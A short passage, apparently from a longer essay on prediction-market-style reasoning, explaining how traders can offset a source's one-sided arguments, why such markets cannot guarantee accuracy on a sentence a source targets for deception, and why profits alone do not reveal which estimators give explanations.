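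A market could also correct for the way a source selects its arguments. Suppose a source presents mainly favourable arguments, so an estimator's figures average 10 percentage points too high. A trader that subtracts 10 points before ordering would make money from traders that accept the figures as they are. If the corrected figures show no lasting bias under patient weightings, the market's prices come to follow them. However, a source could give honest arguments about a million sentences and then mislead the market about the one it cares about. Budgets would limit the losses of traders that believed it, but no theorem would guarantee an accurate price for that sentence.

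Profits also don't show which estimators give reasons for their estimates. A program that predicts the next interval from the results of earlier ones can earn as much as a program that explains why small primes matter. Anyone who wants the explanation needs a separate test of the arguments, such as the proposed score, which increases when an argument makes a fact more probable and decreases with the argument's length.
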